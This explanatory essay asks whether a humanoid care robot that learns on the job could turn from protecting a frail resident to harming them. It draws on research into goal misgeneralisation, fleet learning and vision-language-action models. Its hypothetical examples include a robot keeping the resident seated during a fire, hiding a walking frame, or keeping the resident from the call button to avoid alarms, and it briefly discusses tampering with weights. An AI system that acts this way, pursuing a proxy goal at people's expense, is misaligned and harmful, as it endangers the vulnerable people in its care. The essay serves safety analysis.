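# Could a humanoid robot that learns on the job turn from protecting people to harming them, and how would anyone detect it?

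## How a learning humanoid robot works and where its objective is held

A humanoid robot has roughly human proportions, with two arms, a head that carries cameras, and legs or a wheeled base, so it can work in rooms and with tools designed for people. Engineers used to program such robots movement by movement. Newer ones run largely on neural networks, whose behaviour depends on their weights, the numbers set during training. Some research robots also learn on the job, meaning that experience after deployment changes their behaviour by updating their weights or adding stored memories.

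The makers of a robot that works beside people intend it to do its task while keeping people from harm. That intended aim is its protective objective. A robot that keeps learning could depart from it in four ways. Training can give the robot a wrong goal that happened to match the right one in every case the trainers tried. The robot's recognition of people and hazards can change. Its authorised learning can gradually shift its behaviour, which engineers call drift. Somebody can tamper with it by altering its software, weights, data, memory, instructions or training labels without permission. These can look identical from the outside, since each may end with the robot walking into a person it should have walked around. Telling them apart requires knowing something about the robot's parts, which of them change, and where the aim of protecting people is stored, if anywhere.

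The running example is a hypothetical humanoid robot that works nights in a care home and looks after one frail resident, who walks with a frame and falls easily. The robot fetches things, clears the floor, walks beside the resident and calls a nurse when needed. At two in the morning, the resident asks for a glass of water.

### From camera image to movement

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, divides such systems into perception, cognition, planning and action layers, plus an outer layer that adds lasting memory and tool use. Real designs merge or skip some of these layers, but their order roughly matches what happens after the resident speaks.

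A neural network first condenses the raw readings from the robot's cameras and joint sensors. Older systems attached explicit labels at this point, such as "person, two metres away", but many current ones don't. *VLRLA* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that π0.5, a model that several research groups build on, turns the pictures and the instruction together into 968 lists of 2,048 numbers each. Whether the robot has registered the resident as a person then depends on a pattern in those numbers, and no log file records it explicitly.

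The planner, often a language model, breaks the request into steps: go to the kitchenette, take a glass, fill it, come back, hand it over. Some robots have no planner. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave their robots a single short command, such as "Make Tea", for a task lasting several minutes. They list better task decomposition as future work.

Each step then goes to the policy, the learned function that turns sensor readings and instructions into actions. In the robots discussed here, it is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. The VLA in Wang and colleagues' study received images from one head camera and two wrist cameras and sent commands to the arm joints thirty times a second. It produced these commands in short bursts, and the robot carried out each burst in full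 before the network computed the next. In one of Shi and colleagues' experiments, a burst covered two seconds of movement. A frail person can lose their footing in that time, so a care robot built this way would need a faster layer that could react during a burst.

The balance and motor control layer sits below the policy. It keeps the robot upright and converts the policy's target positions into motor commands, which it sends far more often than the policy issues new targets. Engineers commonly set fixed limits on speed and force in this layer. A separate memory stores past attempts, instructions and facts about the resident, which the planner or the policy receives as extra input.

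An early mistake passes down this chain even when every later part works correctly. Li and colleagues describe how a misclassified object leads to flawed reasoning, then an unsafe plan, then a dangerous action. In the care home, perception might mistake the resident, who has slipped to the floor under a blanket, for a heap of laundry. The planner would then add a sensible step, "clear the laundry", the policy would grip the resident firmly, and the motor layer would lift them smoothly.

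### Learning through new weights

The most direct way for robots to learn on the job is to collect experience from many of them, retrain one shared policy on it and send the new weights back. Wang and colleagues did this in May 2026 with sixteen two-armed robots made by AgiBot, the Chinese company that employs most of the researchers. The eight tasks included restocking grocery shelves, brewing tea and packing shoes.

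Training began with imitation of human demonstrations and continued on recorded attempts, including failed ones and sessions in which people had deliberately explored how things go wrong. Once the robots were working, each uploaded its finished attempts to a central computer, which mixed them with the older data, adjusted the policy and sent out a new version every fifty training steps. Operators could take over an arm to correct an attempt, and those corrections also went into the data. The success signal, the label or score the learning process uses to judge an attempt, recorded only whether the attempt ended in success (1) or not (0).

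Four hours of this, about 60 robot-hours of data, raised the average score to 0.95. Imitation alone had reached 0.76, and training on the recorded data had reached 0.88. The score is not quite a success rate, because it gives partial credit for sub-steps on the longer tasks. The robots also finished the long tasks almost 24 seconds faster on average than with the imitation policy. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to fewer hesitations and retries. A label that records only the outcome does not distinguish a wasted pause from a pause that lets somebody pass. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety during execution.

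*Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) scaled the idea to 96 robots and dropped the human corrections. Experts trained the starting policy. After that, operators only reset the scene, monitored safety and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. Successful runs went into a shared store, and the policy learned to imitate the movements in them. When a run failed, the system took the last few seconds before the failure, searched the successful runs for similar moments, and trained the policy more often on those moments.

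Mean success over five tabletop tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3%, in 120 trials per task on robots that had supplied no training data. On phone packaging, the only task that used all 96 robots, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. But a fleet that learns from its own successes can also get worse. With eight robots contributing, the same procedure left the policy worse than its starting point on two tasks. With sixteen robots and the failure search switched off, success on phone packaging fell to 64.2%.

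The training data deserve as much attention as the scores, because everything the robot did in a successful run becomes an example to imitate. If a robot packs the phone correctly while its elbow brushes a bystander, that movement is stored as an example too, unless the operator marks the run as a failure. Neither study reports any measure of how the robots behaved around people, and in both, the policy controlled arms, not a walking body. The studies are good evidence that fleets can learn quickly from sparse labels, but they provide no evidence about whether protective behaviour survives the process.

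### Learning with fixed weights

A robot can also change its behaviour while its weights stay as the maker delivered them. Shi and colleagues added a trainable memory module to an existing VLA and froze all the weights after training. During use, the module receives a growing record of what the robot saw, what it did, what reward followed and where each attempt ended, and it adjusts the robot's next movements accordingly. It was trained to do this on histories of gradual improvement, some from simulation and some from human operators who corrected a larger share of each successive attempt.

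Average success on twelve simulated tasks rose from 50.9% to 63.4%, slightly above the 60.0% that the same base model reached when the researchers retrained its weights. On the six tasks absent from the training histories, it rose less, from 53.3% to 60.6%. The simulator supplied the rewards in these tests. The researchers ran few trials on a real arm. With apples, the base model succeeded in seven of fifteen runs and the adapted model in nine by its fourth attempt. The paper describes a reward passed to the policy in the real-arm trials but does not identify who or what assigned it.

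One of the real-arm experiments is directly relevant to where an objective can be held. A green plate and a yellow plate stood on a table, and the instruction was "put the power adapter into the plate". Only one plate earned a reward, and neither the picture nor the instruction indicated which. Over 44 runs, the robot succeeded more often once it had recorded its first reward. The weights and the instruction had not changed, so the content of the memory determined which plate the arm went to.

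This kind of memory can also be carried over from one run to another. In simulation, loading the history from one run into a fresh one raised first-attempt success on a cup-placing task from about 65% to about 85%. When the history was blanked in a simpler version of the system, success stayed near zero. So an inspector who compared only the weights of two robots could find them identical and miss why the robots act differently.

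Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Dejavu*, built a related system that stores past runs, finds a moment similar to the present one and nudges the frozen policy's action towards what worked then. During deployment, the system stores only runs that reached the goal, and retrieval favours shorter ones. In a care home, it would therefore favour the run from the night the robot crossed the room fastest.

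### What humanoids do today

Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, according to a count by the research firm Counterpoint reported in Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). This is consistent with *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026), which puts shipments for the first half of the year at about 22,000. Most of the growth comes from service work in shops, amusement parks and public transport. Factory and warehouse use remains largely experimental.

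Shipment figures overstate how much work humanoids are doing. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoids were installed in 2025, but only a few thousand were working and most of the rest were bought for entertainment. This is one founder's guess, but it fits what is known of Agility Robotics, an American maker with a long commercial record, which had a single deployment confirmed by a customer and sold no robots in the first half of 2026.

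Humanoid robots are least mature in the settings closest to the care-home case. Figure reports that its robots completed 56% of trials of household chores in 30 unfamiliar homes, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Its competitor 1X offers a home robot whose owners can book a remote human expert for difficult tasks. At a BMW plant, a Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, but it worked behind additional safety barriers and partitions, so people there did not have to rely on its judgement alone. The same article cites a 2025 review of 41 studies of robots for older people, which found benefits for depression and quality of life but also concerns about usability and safety.

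Humanoids that update themselves week by week among the public are probably still rare, though none of the shipment counts separates out machines that learn after delivery. Wu and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that most deployed systems effectively "stop learning", because their weights stay fixed unless somebody retrains the model. The two fleet studies show that deployed robots can keep learning, but they used only 16 and 96 robots. AgiBot, whose machines both studies used, shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*.

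A slower kind of learning may be more common, in which a maker collects data from robots in use, trains the next model on it and ships that model as an update. Tesla keeps this year's Optimus robots inside the company for testing and data collection, according to La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica*. If Tesla trains later versions on that data, experience after deployment will have changed the robots' behaviour.

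### Two meanings of "objective"

The care robot's planner may well have "keep the resident safe" among its written instructions, where anyone with access can read it. The speed and force limits in the motor layer are explicit too. For these parts of the system, it is roughly right to think of a dangerous robot as one whose instructions or limits somebody or something has rewritten.

The policy is different. Training adjusts its weights until its movements score well or resemble good examples, and the result is a function from images and instructions to movements. It usually stores no written goal. Wang and colleagues' system shows how far this goes. During training, a second network called a critic estimates how likely a given movement is to lead to eventual success, and the ideal new policy follows from the old one by the rule

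new probability of action a ∝ old probability of a × exp(Q(a) / T)

where Q(a) is the critic's estimate and T controls how strongly the estimate counts. If T is 0.1 and the critic rates one movement 0.1 above another, the odds in favour of the better-rated movement grow by a factor of about 2.7. The "old" policy in this rule is the one trained on human demonstrations. Q carries information about task success and nothing else, so whatever gentleness the demonstrators showed can enter only through the old probabilities. And the critic, the nearest thing in the system to a stated objective, stays on the central computer. The robots receive the policy alone.

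"Objective" therefore has two senses. The first is what somebody specified, either the protective objective the makers had in mind or the cruder success signal they wrote down. The second is the behavioural objective, the aim that best explains what the robot does, whatever its makers intended. A robot can have a flawless specification and a bad behavioural objective, and inspecting the specification will not reveal the problem.

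It is debatable whether a policy should be described as having goals. One reason to do so is that it helps predict the policy's behaviour. A policy that has learned to make tea can reach the same result from different starting positions and after a botched grasp, and "it is trying to make tea" summarises this better than any list of joint angles. Training on outcomes also selects for any behaviour that produces them. The plate experiment is stronger evidence, because the arm changed its destination in response to reward.

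Much of the training, however, is imitation. The policy in *Learning from Fleet Experience* learns to reproduce recorded movements, and it could copy purposeful movement well without having a purpose of its own. Shi and colleagues note that an unfamiliar camera angle or a rephrased instruction can hinder a VLA. A system that stops pursuing its apparent goal when someone moves the camera may only have had a set of habits. Many different aims can also fit the same record of behavior. A robot that has always stayed clear of the resident might be avoiding injury, contact, or anything that moves.

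The useful test for whether a robot has a goal seems to be whether the supposed goal predicts its behaviour in situations that its training did not cover. By that test, the case for attributing a goal is fairly weak for an arm policy that packs phones, and stronger for a language-model planner that can find several routes to one end. Whether a robot could cause harm does not depend on it being aware of its goals or having wishes. Saying that its behavioural objective is to keep an alarm silent is a prediction about what it will do next.

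### A simplified decision rule

A small formula makes it easier to see what the four routes to harm have in common. Suppose the robot picks, from the actions open to it, the action a with the lowest value of

cost(a) + λ Σ pᵢ hᵢ(a)

Here cost(a) is how much action a delays the task, for example in seconds. For each nearby object i, pᵢ is the probability that the object is a person, and hᵢ(a) is the expected injury from action a if it is. The sum runs over all nearby objects, and λ, the weight on harm, is how many seconds of delay the robot will accept to avoid one unit of injury.

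The rule describes how a well-behaved robot acts, as if it were making this calculation, but real policies contain no such formula. None of the VLAs described above computes a λ, and nobody could find pᵢ by inspecting one.

In the glass-of-water example, suppose a dark shape lies on the floor between the robot and the kitchenette. The direct route takes 10 seconds and passes over the shape, while the detour takes 25 seconds and touches nothing. If p is 0.3, h is 5 for the direct route, and λ is 20, the direct route scores 10 + 20 × 0.3 × 5 = 40. The detour has a lower score of 25, so the robot takes it. It will keep doing so as long as λ × p × h exceeds the 15 seconds that the direct route saves.

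| Route to harm | What changes in the rule | What happens at the dark shape |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal learned in training | A different quantity replaces the harm term, for instance the expected number of fall alarms | The shape triggers no alarm, the direct route scores 10, and the robot walks over it |
| Misjudging people or danger | pᵢ or hᵢ | p drops to 0.12, or h to 2; the direct route scores 22 and wins |
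| Drift | Mainly λ, though experience can also shift pᵢ and hᵢ | λ drops to 8; the direct route scores 22 and wins |
| Tampering | Any term, including the sign of λ | With λ at −20 the direct route scores −20 and wins easily |

When λ, p or h shrinks, the robot becomes indifferent to harm. It will hurt the resident to save fifteen seconds, but it will still take a harmless path that is equally quick. In the last row, λ is negative, so injury counts in an action's favour and the robot would accept a delay to cause it. There is no evident reason why ordinary learning would make λ negative. A wrong goal can still produce behaviour that looks deliberate, because harm may be a means to that goal. For example, a robot that minimises alarms could do well by keeping the resident away from the call button.

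Watching the robot is not enough to find the cause, because lowering λ to 8, p to 0.12 or h to 2 gives the same score, 22, and the same steps across the floor. Only the product of the three affects this choice, so engineers need other situations to tell them apart. They could put a realistic dummy in full light, so that p is close to 1, and make the detour take 60 seconds longer than the direct route. If the robot's only fault is that it reads dark shapes poorly, the harm term is now 20 × 1 × 5 = 100 and it goes round. If its λ has fallen to 8, the harm term is 40 and it walks straight on. A fault in h can produce that second result too, but it would tend to be confined to one kind of danger, such as stepping on someone, whereas a lower λ would also show up with hot drinks, doors and stairs.

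## Goal misgeneralisation: learning the wrong goal from correct training

A care robot can have the wrong goal before it starts work, even if its makers labelled every training attempt correctly. Suppose they staged thousands of night scenes in which a frail resident tries to get up alone, and marked an attempt as a success whenever the resident came to no harm. In nearly all of those scenes, the safest outcome is that the resident sits back down. A robot that learned to protect the resident and a robot that learned to keep the resident seated would earn the same marks and look the same to anyone watching. They would first behave differently when a fire alarm sounded and the second robot kept the resident seated.

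Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In new situations, the system competently pursues a wrong goal that matched the intended one in training. "Keep the resident seated" is a proxy goal because it requires the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training situations but not in all situations. The fire alarm is a distinguishing situation, where the two goals require different actions.

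Two other failures could leave the resident in a burning room. The robot may be incompetent and get stuck against the bed while trying to lead the resident out. Or its makers may have written a bad success signal, such as one that gives the robot a point for every minute the resident stays in the chair.

Scoring the robot's behaviour during the fire with its own training signal shows whether the signal was bad. A robot trained on the point-per-minute signal scores well as the room fills with smoke, so the fault lies in the signal. A robot with the proxy goal scores badly, because its makers' signal counted harm to the resident. An incompetent robot also scores badly, but it moves badly, while the robot with the proxy goal walks smoothly to the armchair, stands in the way and coaxes the resident to sit down.

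### The CoinRun experiment

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error and actions that lead to reward become more likely. Their best-known test uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the character starts on the left and dodges enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin.

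In every training level, the researchers put the coin at the far right, next to a wall. A program generated the levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. Then the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still played well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout training, but "get the coin" and "run right" had earned the same points in every training level. More training on such levels would not have distinguished between the two goals.

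The researchers also tested whether the agent had learned to run to the wall, which would explain the same behaviour. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. However, the critic's estimates of future reward peaked just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different proxies, and an engineer who used the critic to identify the agent's goal would have been wrong.

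In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it far more reliably, and higher shares helped further. The problem was harder to fix in a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. The agent kept using location as a guide until the researchers spread the cheese over a fairly large region of the maze.

It is hard to foresee which proxy a system will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape, although the training reward favoured neither. They expect systems to pick up proxies that are easier to learn than the real goal, because these proxies depend on simpler features or bring reward more often. "The resident is seated" would qualify on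 both counts, because a robot can check it from a single camera image but cannot see an injury that never happened.

### A definition for any learning system

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that is not tied to reward, so it also covers imitation, which makes up much of robot training. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system in a new situation is capable of the intended goal, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. "Capable" means that a small amount of further training, or a better prompt, would be enough to make the system do the task well. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal or want to pursue it, so it can be used without settling whether policies really have goals.

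In one example, an agent in a simulated landscape had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert visited them correctly and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a guide that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this guide and was penalised repeatedly, even though its inputs included its past reward. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This failure was incompetence, and it lowered the score less, because an agent that does nothing usually scores about zero.

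Another example from Shah and colleagues applies directly to robots that learn on the job. An agent that learned continuously, with no separate training phase, earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly the fewer were left. At first it was so clumsy that chopping faster always earned more reward, so its experience didn't distinguish "chop sustainably" from "chop as fast as possible". The two goals led to different results only once the agent became good at chopping. It then usually cleared the whole forest and went a long time with almost no reward before it learned restraint. A care robot that starts out too slow to hurry anybody could run into the same problem, because every gain in speed looks like progress until the robot is fast enough to pull a resident off balance.

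In the other example, the model's weights did not change. The researchers gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples in which it asked for the values of two unknowns and then did a sum. When given a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher asked, "What's 6?" It had learned to ask at least one question before answering. A planner that adapts using examples stored in memory could learn a proxy goal in the same way.

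A failure counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the robot still acts competently, which excludes some failures that look similar in training. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, a first-person account by a student at the University of Toronto, describes six weeks spent training a simulated humanoid for the BEHAVIOR-1K household challenge. The policy accurately predicted recorded movements, including ones held back from training, but when it controlled the robot, the robot jittered in place and occasionally jerked violently. The policy had learned to continue whatever motion the joints were already making but not to start one. The student's team fixed this by hiding the joint positions during part of the training, at first 60% of the time.

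The student calls this specification gaming, the usual term for exploiting a badly written reward. By the definitions above, capability failure is a better description. The cause resembles goal misgeneralisation, since a simple rule fitted the training data and failed in use, but a robot that jitters on the spot is not competently pursuing any goal. It could still hurt somebody within reach, but any operator would notice the fault within seconds, whereas a robot that skilfully and patiently kept a resident seated could pass for a good carer.

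### When training permits a proxy goal

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show formally how rare situations that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy can be before training stops ruling out the proxy. They treat each training scene as a separate situation and sort situations by comparing the two goals.

A situation is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal, so training there cannot reveal that the proxy is wrong. A situation is distinguishing, by a margin C, if some policy that is best for the proxy scores more than C below the best possible score on the intended goal. The share of distinguishing situations is α in training and β in deployment, with β larger than α.

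Training never finds the perfect policy, so the analysis allows some slack. Scores run from 0 to 1, V(π) is the average intended-goal score of policy π over the training situations, and V* is the best average that any policy could reach. Training may end with any policy for which

V(π) ≥ V* − ε

where ε is the slack. Now take a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. In non-distinguishing situations it loses nothing. In distinguishing situations it can lose at most 1, because the scores run from 0 to 1. Its total shortfall is therefore

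V* − V(π) = α × (average loss in distinguishing situations) ≤ α

If α is no greater than ε, this policy falls within the slack and training may return it. Such a policy can fall short by more than β × C in deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove only that this outcome is possible. Its likelihood depends on which policies a given network and training method tend to find, which the theorem does not model.

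In the care-home case, suppose the makers stage 100,000 scenes and 100 of them include a fire alarm, so α is 0.001. A scene scores 1 if the resident comes to no harm and 0 otherwise, and the slack ε is 0.01. The robot that always keeps the resident seated scores 1 in the 99,900 ordinary scenes and 0 in the 100 with a fire alarm. Its average is 0.999, which is 0.001 below a perfect score and well within the slack.

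Another robot might handle every fire correctly but let the resident fall in 900 ordinary scenes. Its average of 0.991 is also within the slack, but a maker who picked the higher score would choose the robot that keeps people in burning rooms. That robot would be outside the slack only if more than 1,000 of the 100,000 scenes were fires, or more than 2,000 if it lost only half a point in each fire.

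A slack of 0.01 is also optimistic for current robots. The sixteen-robot fleet that Wang and colleagues trained reached an average score of 0.95, so its slack was about 0.05 if a perfect score was attainable. With that much slack, the fleet could have learned a proxy goal that failed completely in one situation out of twenty.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues mainly consider β close to 1, where most deployment situations are distinguishing. A care home is different because fires are rare in deployment as well as in training. If they make up 0.1% of the robot's situations, its average performance after deployment will look as good as it did in training, and the operator will see nothing wrong in the statistics until there is a fire. The danger lies in how much the robot loses in a fire, which the average hides.

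### Training against the worst case

Abdel Sadek and colleagues study an alternative to averaging called minimax-regret training. A policy's regret in a given situation is the best possible score there minus the score the policy gets. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose worst regret is as small as possible. In practice, one procedure keeps choosing the situations where the policy currently has the most regret, and the policy trains on those.

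In the care-home example, the robot that keeps the resident seated has a regret of 0 in ordinary scenes and 1 in a fire. The contest would keep training it on fires until it learned to help the resident out. A policy that can tell its situations apart could in principle do the best thing in each, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every situation, and therefore in any mixture of situations it could meet in deployment. Setting ε to 0.01 rules out a policy with a regret of 1 in a fire, however rare fires are in the original data.

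The proof depends on conditions that a robot maker would struggle to meet. The policy's inputs must show which situation the robot is in, so the guarantee weakens for a robot that cannot hear the alarm. The training system must be able to produce the situation that distinguishes the intended goal from the proxy, so a simulator without fires cannot help. The success signal must also be correct in that situation. An operator who had spent weeks marking "resident left the chair" as a failure might do so again in the fire scene, which would train the robot to pursue the proxy.

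Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training on three small maze games with a simulated mouse, varying α from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The cheese usually lay in the top left corner in one game and on a dish in another. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and most training levels had more chests than keys. The researchers then tested the trained policies on levels where the proxy failed.

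Ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mixture, produced the wrong goal in the corner and key games until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, 1% was enough to prevent this, and in CoinRun, 2% was enough. These figures suggest that no single percentage is safe for every proxy, and that a maker would have to find the right one for each.

The regret-based methods did better in most conditions. When 1% of the levels in the corner game were distinguishing levels, all of these methods taught the mouse to go for the cheese. The strongest version taught the right goal in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, but it calculated regret with a program that solved each maze exactly, and no such program exists for a care home. The more realistic versions estimated the best possible score from the best one the mouse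 had achieved so far. In the key game, high scores were hard to reach by chance, so this estimate was too low to show how much the mouse was losing, and one of the regret-based methods did worse than ordinary training.

When the training mixture contained no distinguishing levels, the methods that only replay levels had none to replay. A method that also edits levels could still succeed if its edits could create distinguishing ones. For a robot, someone would have to supply a simulator that can add a fire to a quiet night, which requires thinking of fires, or of alarms, smoke and exits, in advance.

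### Evidence from robots

Many vision-language-action models (VLAs) have a less dramatic but well-documented proxy problem: they are meant to follow the instruction, but have learned to do whatever people usually did in that scene. This is probably because operators collect robot data by repeating one task many times in one setting. If a scene with a cabinet always comes with the instruction "open the cabinet", the model can work out the task from the image alone, without using the instruction.

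Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this as a limit on information:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left-hand side is how much the robot's action a reveals about the instruction ℓ beyond what the picture v reveals. It cannot exceed the right-hand side, H(ℓ | v), which is how uncertain the instruction remains once the picture is known. If four tasks are equally likely in a scene, this limit is 2 bits. If each scene has only one task, the limit is 0, and a policy that imitates the data gains nothing by using the instruction. In the terms used above, every training scene is then non-distinguishing and α is 0.

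To measure the effect, they trained a model with the instructions removed. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks for a humanoid, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, against 47.8% for a model trained with instructions. On tasks where the same scene could call for several different actions, it succeeded 9.8% of the time, against 97.4% for the model trained with instructions. These results show that the data permitted the shortcut, but not that a model trained with instructions takes it.

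Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *When Vision Overrides Language*. They built LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 simulated tasks that reuse scenes from LIBERO, a benchmark widely used to train and test VLAs. Each task gives the robot a new but feasible instruction in a familiar scene, such as picking up an object that had only been part of the background. They ran each model 50 times per task and recorded how often it completed the requested task and how often it completed the scene's original training task instead, averaging the results over four groups of tasks.

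| Model | Completed the requested task | Completed the old training task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 13.8% | 39.3% |

The right-hand column shows that the robots often carried out the wrong task from start to finish. A supervisor who saw only the movement would have had no reason to step in.

Low scores on the requested task could still reflect a lack of skill, and the definition of goal misgeneralisation requires capability. To check, Fang and colleagues removed the object of the old training task from 15 of the scenes and kept the new instructions the same. Average success for three of the models doubled, from 20.0% to 40.0%, so some of their earlier failures were not due to a lack of skill. π0.5 rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. OpenVLA-OFT reached only 14.4%, which suggests that many of its failures do reflect a lack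 of skill. π0.5 therefore fits the definition better than OpenVLA-OFT, even though OpenVLA-OFT has the most lopsided results in the table.

The same thing happened on a physical arm. The researchers gave π0.5 twenty demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups, and one demonstration each for the left and right cups. When they asked for the left cup, the arm took the middle one in eight of ten trials and picked it up cleanly every time. In another scene, they trained it to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When they asked for only the apple, it often added the banana.

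A few extra demonstrations helped, though unevenly. With no demonstrations of putting a cup in a basket, the arm succeeded in none of ten trials, and with two it succeeded in eight. For the right-hand cup, two demonstrations produced only two successes. Fang and colleagues also tried a correction that needs no new demonstrations. It compares the model's proposed movement with the movement predicted from the picture alone, and exaggerates the difference. In simulation, their better version raised π0.5's success on requested tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% and cut its completion of old tasks from 60.9% to 36.2%, so the robot still did the wrong task more often than the right one.

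A model can also learn a proxy for a single word. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a simulated coffee-making task with two objects, one above the other. The instruction identified the correct object by either position or colour. The models had seen all the objects and locations in training and had learned the movements. Only the pairing of instruction and layout was new. GR00T-N1.6, one of Nvidia's models for humanoids, chose the correct object every time when the instruction named a position, but 5% of the time when it named a colour.

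A model that had never learned colours would have been right about half the time. GR00T-N1.6 scored 5%, which means it had learned a specific wrong rule. In training, the word "red" had been paired with a downward movement, and when the researchers put the red object on top, the arm still moved down.

### Movements or goals?

A serious objection to reading these results as wrong goals is that the robots may only be replaying movements. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) take this view in *LIBERO-PRO*, with good evidence. Models that scored above 90% on the standard LIBERO tests fell to around zero when the researchers moved objects or made small changes to the task. When they took the target object away, the arm still closed its gripper where the object used to be, so it did not seem to be pursuing any object. When they replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of letters, the arm made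 nearly the same movement as before. Zhou and colleagues call this rote memorisation.

Later work largely supports them. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the positions of the requested object and another object in five simulated tasks, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of six VLAs almost always went to the place where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

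Langosco and colleagues had already proposed a way to settle such questions by comparing two explanations of a system's path: that it is heading for some goal, or that it is following a fixed table of moves. In a small grid world, their method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location was goal-directed. The probability was about 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got lost when it started somewhere else. The calculation becomes unmanageable in large environments, so nobody can run it directly on a humanoid. But testers can still apply the underlying idea by changing the starting point or blocking the route and seeing whether the system finds another way to the same end.

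The CoinRun agent passes that test easily, since it reached the right-hand end of levels it had never seen. The robot results are mixed. Grasping at empty air fails the test. The cup experiment does better because Fang and colleagues moved the objects between trials. A fixed movement would have missed the middle cup, so the arm must have used its cameras to find it. Even so, "go to the middle cup" could be a habit guided by vision, and the experiment did not put obstacles in the way to test how persistent the arm was.

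Zhang and colleagues also found signs that π0.5 has learned more than a memorised route. An instruction can influence the model's movements through the image, where the model can find the named object, and also by a direct path from the words to the movement. By a stricter count, the unaltered model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. This fell to 0 when the researchers blocked the path through the image and rose to 64 when they blocked the direct path.

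The model was thus partly able to locate the object and act on its location, but a learned association between the words and the old place usually overrode this ability. In the original scenes, 199 of 200 episodes still succeeded with the direct path blocked. As long as the object stayed in its usual place, both paths led there, so no test in those scenes could have revealed the conflict.

On balance, the objection is right about much of the robot evidence. Most of these arms learned a place or a routine, and describing that as pursuing a goal does little to help predict what they will do. The results still support the account of how training goes wrong. The training data included hardly any situations where right and wrong behaviour would differ, and the models often learned the wrong behaviour and carried it out well. None of these studies involved a person who could be hurt, so they provide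 no direct evidence about protective objectives.

What happens to the resident in the fire would depend on whether the robot had only memorised a movement or had learned a proxy goal. A robot with only a memorised movement would repeat the gesture that used to return the resident to the armchair, and would miss once the resident was past the chair. A robot with the goal of keeping the resident seated would follow them to the door and, if it could plan well, might move their walking frame out of reach.

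Makers have strong commercial reasons to get rid of memorised movements, because a robot that fails when somebody moves a cup is of little use. They can do this by varying the furniture, lighting and positions of objects in training. Langosco and colleagues list that kind of variety as a precondition for goal misgeneralisation, because a system trained without it tends to memorise instead. If the makers vary everything except whether sitting down is the safe thing to do, α does not change, and the robot gets better at keeping the resident in the chair, wherever the chair is.

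## When the goal stays the same but the robot misjudges what is a person or a danger

A care robot can learn the right goal and still hurt the resident, because it protects only what it recognises as a person, and only from dangers it recognises. If the resident slips to the floor under a blanket and the robot mistakes them for bedding, it may push a linen trolley over them, even though its goal of protecting people hasn't changed.

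### From image to category to action

The error starts in perception, where a network uses the camera image to estimate what each object is. The planner or policy then uses that estimate, and the harm an action would do to such an object, to choose how the robot moves. In the simplified decision rule, p is the probability that the object is a person, h is the expected injury and λ is the weight on harm.

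Suppose the penalty is 1 for stopping and 50 for an injury, and λ is 1. Carrying on incurs no penalty if the shape is bedding and a penalty of 50 if it is the resident, so the expected penalty is 50 × p. The robot stops when this exceeds 1, or when p is above 0.02. If p is 0.05, the expected penalty for carrying on is 2.5 and the robot stops. If p falls to 0.01, the expected penalty is 0.5 and the robot keeps going. This drop of four percentage points ends the protection, although λ and the penalty for an injury have not changed.

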